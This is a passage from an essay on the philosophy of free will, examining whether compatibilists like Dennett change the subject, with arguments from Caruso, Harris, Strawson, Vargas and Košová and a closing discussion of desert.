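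Caruso replied that free will differs from most things that people have had false theories about, because people didn't arrive at the idea only by theorising. They also seem to experience free will in themselves, as a libertarian power, whenever they choose. If that experience helps to determine what "free will" means, only such a power could be free will. Caruso thinks that nobody has one, so he concludes that the term refers to nothing.

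This directly challenges illusionist compatibilists, who accept the same description of the experience but deny that it affects what people mean by "free will". It also threatens Deery's second standard, since a substitute for libertarian freedom would not be free will, even if it filled the same role well. It has much less force against Horgan, who denies that the experience is libertarian.

Caruso needs more than the premise that experience helps to fix the meaning of terms like "free choice". People's experience of colour helps to fix what they mean by "red", and most of them still call apples red after learning some physics. Experience may only pick out examples, and scientists can then discover what the examples have in common. Deery and Nahmias describe a view on which "free choice" works like "water". It refers to whatever abilities people actually use when they make clearly free choices,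 provided that those abilities form a genuine kind. Such abilities could exist whether or not determinism is true.

To reach his conclusion, Caruso has to show that the experience sets a condition that anything must meet to be free will, and doesn't just pick out examples of it. Some words, such as "pain", do seem to work this way, since nothing could be a pain if nobody felt it. But free will is supposed to be a power and not a feeling, and people regularly attribute it to others without sharing their experience. When the parent says that Liam chose freely to phone her on her day off, she relies on what she knows about him, for example that nobody forced him to call.

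## The charge that compatibilists change the subject

Caruso concluded that "free will" refers to nothing, because nobody has the power that people seem to experience. A related complaint is that compatibilists keep the term alive by attaching it to something else. Spelled out, the charge is:

1. By "free will", people mean the freedom they seem to have when they choose.
2. They seem to be the conscious source of their choices, and to be able to choose differently with everything up to that moment the same.
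3. Nobody has that freedom if determinism is true.
4. Compatibilists use "free will" for something that people could have in a deterministic world.
5. So compatibilists deny the freedom that people seem to have, and give its name to something else.

Immanuel Kant made an early version of this charge in his *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), against philosophers who called an action free if its causes lay inside the agent, in her own thoughts and desires. He called this a "wretched subterfuge". If earlier states of a thief's mind made his theft inevitable, Kant argued, those states were no longer in his power when he stole, even though they were inside him. He would have only the freedom of a turnspit, a device that turns a roast by itself once wound up. Dennett could answer that many thieves, unlike a turnspit, respond to their circumstances and stop when they see a policeman. This would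 not have satisfied Kant, who thought morality required that the thief could have refrained from stealing.

Kant was mainly concerned with morality. The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris applied the charge to experience, and he and Dennett argued about it for years.

### Pick a city

Harris argues in *Free Will* (2012) that people can discover by introspection that they lack free will. In one exercise, quoted in Sloww's *Free Will Thought Experiments*, he asks people to think of any city in the world and notice what choosing it is like. He calls this "as free a decision as you are ever going to make". A few names come to mind, and you settle on one.

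*Contra Sam Harris on Free Will*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2026, quotes another version, in which you pick a film. You know that *The Wizard of Oz* is a film, but perhaps it didn't occur to you. If so, Harris argues, you couldn't have picked it, and you had no say in whether it came to mind. If someone could return your brain to its earlier state, with any random events the same, you would again fail to think of it. "Where is the freedom in that?" he asks. He concludes that you, as the conscious witness of your inner life, don't make decisions but only witness them once they are made.

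In his 2014 review of Harris's book, Dennett quoted Harris's remark that we don't know what we intend to do until the intention arises, and added in brackets, "True, but so what?" He had observed much the same thing in *Elbow Room*, where he wrote that we witness a decision's arrival. Harris had inferred that people do not author their thoughts and actions in the way they generally suppose. Dennett replied that they might author them in a slightly different way.

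In Dennett's 1978 example, a woman choosing between Chicago and Swarthmore doesn't choose which considerations occur to her, but she does decide what to make of them. In Harris's exercise, the names of cities also occur to people unchosen, but people then have almost nothing to decide, because any city will do. Harris thinks this makes the choice as free as a choice can be. But it also removes the reasons that compatibilists think free choices depend on, much as Libet's task did.

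The LessWrong essay describes what its author noticed while picking a film. The author deliberately tried to remember some, perhaps with a hint such as Halloween, and a few titles came to mind. The author then imagined saying each one, rejected any that were unsuitable, and settled on an answer. A warning that everyone would laugh at *My Little Pony* could have changed the result. The author concedes that the titles originate unconsciously but argues that conscious thought still governs what happens to them. *Better Will* (Vinding, 2025) makes a similar point about slower decisions. Someone who has deliberated for months may be able to list in writing the considerations that persuaded her, so it is misleading to say that her decision just arose.

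Harris can ask why those considerations persuaded her. He wrote that someone who clears her house of sweets can't know why she was able to do it today but not yesterday. Dennett answered that she often can, since she may remember exactly what train of thought led to it. Harris could then ask why she had that train of thought, and eventually she would have no answer. This shows that nobody chooses all the causes of their choices. To conclude that she is only a witness, Harris would also need to assume that making a decision requires having chosen whatever led to it.

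The exercise also does not show that the choice of a city had a cause. People who try it find no cause that produces the names, just as they find no self that selects them. Philosophy News points out that a libertarian who looks inward and finds no cause can treat that as some reason to think the choice was free.

### Atlantis and Sicily

Harris and Dennett agree about most of the facts. Harris (2012), in *Free Will and "Free Will"*, gives the example of learning Mandarin. If he attends classes, hires a tutor and spends his holidays in China, these efforts will cause him to speak some Mandarin, even if earlier causes determined that he would make them. But he thinks Dennett has "simply changed the subject" by calling such abilities free will.

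In Harris's view, Dennett treats free will like colour, which people can keep talking about after they learn some physics. Harris compares free will to the impression of seeing a whole room sharply and all at once, which people can discover is false by paying close attention. We could redefine "visual continuity" to fit what the eyes do, but if the false impression regularly led drivers to run people over, redefining the term wouldn't prevent the accidents. Harris thinks belief in free will does this kind of harm, because it makes hatred and revenge seem justified.

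Dennett preferred to compare free will to the sun. When people learned that the sun doesn't go round the earth, they didn't decide that there was no sun. Harris (2014) replied in *The Marionette's Lament* that thoughts, efforts and reasoning are real, like the sun, but that free will is no more real than the sun's journey round the earth.

He also imagined a world in which almost everyone believes in Atlantis, and compatibilists say that it exists and is Sicily. Sicily is an island and fits some of the old stories. But it never sank, and people were enchanted by Atlantis largely because they thought a great civilisation had vanished under the sea.

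These analogies can't settle the matter, because each assumes an answer about what is essential to free will. Dennett has kept the important part if people mostly use the idea to distinguish choice from compulsion, but he has lost it if they mostly use it to regard wrongdoers as the ultimate source of their own evil. The LessWrong essay takes Dennett's side, arguing that everyday practices depend on whether someone could have acted differently for different reasons, and never on whether she could have done so with every atom in the same place. That may be right about courts and friendships, but the charge is about what people feel they have, which might include something their practices don't need.

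Harris had a better argument in the book, where he accused Dennett of a "bait and switch". He wrote that people feel identical to one channel of information in their conscious minds, but Dennett tells them they are everything that goes on in their bodies. Harris added that we are also made of stardust, but we don't feel like stardust. Dennett replied that he had thought hard about this passage and still wasn't sure he understood it. Harris himself believes the ordinary picture of the self is wrong, so it seems reasonable for a philosopher to correct it before explaining how people can be free.

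Harris replied that he was separating what people experience from what they don't, not offering a theory of the self. The parent may well believe that unconscious processes in her brain are part of her, but she doesn't feel them, and calling them hers doesn't make her feel in control of them. Harris is right that enlarging the self doesn't explain her experience. At most it shows that she really did make the decision. To explain why the decision seemed to come from something smaller, Dennett needs his separate claim that people only infer a deciding self, and the evidence for that is weaker.

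### The premise that divides them

Dennett agreed with Harris that nobody has libertarian freedom, and he acknowledged that he was offering something different. In *Freedom Evolves*, he told readers who think free will requires an immaterial soul that free will in their sense does not exist (quoted in Košová, *Compatibilism and Conscious Will*, 2015). So he accepted premises 3 and 4.

Dennett doubted premise 2. Harris had written that most people feel they have a freedom compatibilists don't defend, and Dennett called this a guess. He cited a 2005 study in which Nahmias and three colleagues found that between 60% and 80% of participants gave compatibilist answers. Harris thought those participants had probably not understood determinism. The later experiments by Nadelhoffer and colleagues show that his concern was justified, although misunderstandings can push people's answers in either direction.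 Harris also pointed to the objection he hears most often, that if there is no free will, it is pointless to write books trying to convince anyone. He took this to show that people think they control what they believe. He granted that some of these critics are probably confusing determinism with fatalism, and that confusion alone might explain the objection.

The main disagreement is about premise 1. Dennett wrote that even if most people think they have an impossible kind of freedom, "that settles nothing", because they may also think they have other kinds that are possible and more worth wanting. Harris calls the feeling that one could have done otherwise "the very phenomenon we should be talking about". He defines free will by what people seem to feel rather than, as Dennett did, by what makes it important.

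But Harris's other claims make it harder for him to rely on that feeling. He wrote that "the illusion of free will is itself an illusion", meaning that the sense of being free disappears when people pay attention to their experience. He said they then find no free will, and that "our experience is perfectly compatible with this truth". If so, choosing doesn't feel libertarian, and people who say it does are misdescribing it. Terry Horgan, a compatibilist, thinks so too. Dennett would then be ignoring a false belief about experience, not an experience, and he was open about wanting to correct people's beliefs.

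Harris could answer with his example of vision. The room looks uniformly sharp to people who aren't checking, and most never do. Similarly, the parent may have an impression of libertarian freedom that would vanish if she examined it. This is a fair reply, but it would let an unexamined impression determine what "free will" means. It's not obvious why compatibilists should defer to an impression that Harris considers unreliable.

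Harris had mocked compatibilism as the creed that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings. In 2019 Dennett wrote, "He is right," and added that loving your strings includes protecting them from anyone who would make you a puppet.

### Having made oneself

Galen Strawson has a different reason for thinking that compatibilists offer people less than they seem to have. The argument he calls the Basic Argument, in Strawson, *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), can be put like this:

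1. People do what they do, in the situation they are in, because of the way they are.
2. So to be truly responsible for what they do, they must be truly responsible for the way they are, at least in certain mental respects.
3. To be truly responsible for that, they must have chosen to be that way.
4. But they would have made that choice because of the way they already were, and they would have to be truly responsible for that too, and so on without end.
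5. So nobody is truly responsible for anything.

Strawson uses "true responsibility" to mean the kind that could make it just to send someone to eternal torment in hell. The parent keeps her promise because she is conscientious. She may have worked at becoming conscientious, but only because she already cared about being reliable. If a chance event in her brain made her care, she didn't create that concern either, so the argument doesn't depend on determinism.

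Strawson nevertheless thinks that choosing makes people feel responsible in exactly this way. In his example, you go to buy a cake with your last £10 note, and someone on the steps of the shop is collecting money for Oxfam. You stop, and it seems completely clear that what you do next is up to you and that you will be ultimately responsible for it. Strawson thinks you will feel this even if you believe in determinism and know that in five minutes you will be able to say that your choice was determined.

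Dennett thought nobody should want what Strawson says we lack. He called the idea of being the original cause of oneself nonsense, and wrote that lacking ultimate responsibility "is not a moral blemish". People can still be partly or largely responsible for what they do and for the characters they develop. In *Freedom Evolves*, he compared this kind of regress to a joke argument from the philosopher David Sanford. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother, so there must have been either infinitely many mammals or none. There haven't been infinitely many, so there are no mammals. The mistake is to assume there must have been a first mammal, when mammals developed gradually from animals that weren't.

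Harris raises the same problem about an individual life. He imagines a four-year-old's first moment of self-control, which must come from causes that have nothing to do with the child's freedom. Dennett agreed that children don't make themselves autonomous, but he thought they grow into autonomy and can then be answerable for how they use it.

The comparison with mammals shows that self-control can come from things without it, which Strawson can accept. But his second premise is that people can be responsible for an action only if they are already responsible for the character behind it. An animal is a mammal because of its own features, whatever its ancestors were like, and Dennett thought that responsibility similarly depends on the abilities a person has now. He therefore has to reject that premise, since no amount of gradual development would satisfy it.

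Ordinary morality doesn't clearly favour either side. Hartman argues in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that common sense partly supports the demand for self-creation and partly contradicts it. People may soften towards a cruel man when they hear about his childhood, for example, but they also admire naturally kind people without asking how they came to be kind. Hartman thinks this ambivalence makes Strawson's argument unpersuasive.

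The feeling on the steps of the shop doesn't clearly support Strawson's premise either. Someone deciding between a cake and a charity feels that the choice is up to her, but she is probably not thinking about where her character came from. The requirement that she have made herself the way she is comes up only when a philosopher asks what could justify the feeling. A compatibilist can therefore accept Strawson's description of the moment and reject his account of what it would take for the feeling to be true.

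### One word with two criteria

In a 2014 comment for the journal *Methode*, Dennett helped his critics by admitting that the everyday concept of free will has two criteria that are "well nigh inconsistent". The moral criterion is that free will must matter to responsibility, and the metaphysical criterion is that a determined choice isn't free. For many years he had given the moral criterion priority. Why Evolution Is True's *Is Dennett rethinking free will?* (2014) reproduces the passage.

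Scientists Dennett met at a workshop on naturalism understood free will in the metaphysical sense, cheerfully denied that they had it, and thought this had no bearing on morality. They advised him to leave the term to the libertarians and ask whether science threatens "moral competence". Dennett said he was beginning to see the benefits of dropping the term, though that would also take a lot of explaining. The biologist and blogger Jerry Coyne hoped that Dennett was relenting. But Dennett was reconsidering only the term, and he was still defending free will by name several years later.

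If Dennett was right about the two criteria, the charge applies to some people who deny free will as well as to compatibilists. Compatibilists keep the moral criterion but drop the metaphysical one. Someone who denies free will but says that morality can continue much as before keeps the metaphysical criterion and drops much of the importance that free will was supposed to have.

Manuel Vargas avoids suspicion of trickery by saying openly that he is changing the idea of free will. He separates what people think about free will from what they ought to think. He believes that the ordinary idea is partly libertarian and that we have no good reason to think people have the power it describes. He recommends keeping the word and correcting the idea, a position he calls revisionism and defends at length in *Building Better Beings* (2013). He thinks the corrected idea deserves the old name because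 it can still justify praise and blame, which help people become better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them.

Harris complains that compatibilists rarely acknowledge how Sicily differs from Atlantis. Vargas does acknowledge it. Dennett often did too, but he also disputed that ordinary people believed in Atlantis, which makes his position harder to identify. But Vargas justifies his concept by what it does for praise and blame, and that gives no reason to think the parent's feeling that she could press either button is accurate. Because he admits that his concept departs from the ordinary idea, he has to say that the feeling is false if it is as libertarian as that idea.

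Michaela Košová wants to keep the ordinary idea of free will as it is. She agrees with Harris that Dennett changed the subject, but thinks both men confuse two ways of describing the world. Water is liquid and transparent in everyday life, although no single molecule is. She argues that conscious free will is likewise real in the everyday picture and an illusion in the scientific one. She admits in a footnote that the comparison is imperfect, because scientists explain liquidity rather than deny it. Her proposal may describe how people will go on thinking, but it doesn't show that the ordinary idea is true, because people may find a false idea indispensable.

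### Without the words "free will"

In 2011 David Chalmers suggested testing whether a dispute is merely verbal by forbidding the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree about anything. The table shows this test applied to Harris and Dennett.

| Claim | Harris | Dennett |
|---|---|---|
| With the past, the laws and any chance events the same, a person would make the same choice | Accepts it | Accepts it |
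| Reasons, effort and training change what people do | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Nobody is the ultimate source of their own character | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Most people have the impression that they are free in the libertarian sense | Accepts it, but thinks the impression disappears under close attention | Doubts it |
| Wrongdoers can deserve punishment | Rejects it, but allows punishment that does good | Accepts it, and justifies the practice by the good it does |

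So the dispute is largely, but not entirely, verbal. The fourth claim is about psychology, and better experiments might settle it. The fifth is about desert, which is also the main subject of Caruso and Dennett's *Just Deserts* (2021).

Caruso defines free will as the control a person would need for "basic" desert. Someone who knowingly does wrong deserves blame in this sense simply because she did it, whether or not blaming her does any good. He thinks nobody has that control. Dennett agreed with him that retributive punishment is unjustified, but insisted that people can deserve penalties. A footballer who commits a serious foul deserves a red card, even though red cards exist because they make the game work better. Caruso doubted that such talk of desert makes sense without retribution. In his foreword, Derk Pereboom judges the two "substantively quite close" on the basics of free will,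 and part of their dispute seems to have shifted from what "free" means to what "deserve" means.

The question about desert is real, even if those two don't disagree about it much. Pereboom describes a man who brutally murders everyone else on a remote island. The man can't reform or leave, and nobody will ever visit. If he still deserves to be punished, the reason can't be that punishing him would have good consequences.

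*Contra Myself on Free Will* (2026), which the same author wrote soon after the LessWrong essay, acknowledges the force of such cases. It gives a similar one and suggests that a person might deserve blame simply because her own deliberation produced the wrongdoing. It also questions Harris's view that understanding the causes of behaviour makes hatred irrational but leaves love unharmed, since a saint didn't choose her genes or upbringing any more than a murderer did.

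The same essay discusses the feeling of choosing. Its author imagines showing a college freshman, who thinks his life could go in a thousand directions, photographs of his actual future. They show his accounting degree, his wife Sarah, his two children and his house in Plano, Texas. It is a good life, but he no longer feels free, although his future is no more determined than it was before he saw them. The author concludes that the feeling depends on ignorance, and that compatibilists must therefore admit that much of what people value in it is an illusion.

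Readers objected that the freshman could use the photographs to live differently, just as the contrary box does the opposite of any prediction it receives. The author had tried to avoid this problem by having someone wipe the freshman's memory afterwards, but conceded that the example was weak. Even if the example works, it doesn't show that the freshman was under an illusion before he saw the photographs. On Kapitan's account, his options looked open because nothing he knew or believed ruled them out, and he was right about that. He was wrong only if it also seemed to him that nothing at all had settled his future. If he valued that, he has lost something he cared about, even if Dennett has a good use for the word "freedom".
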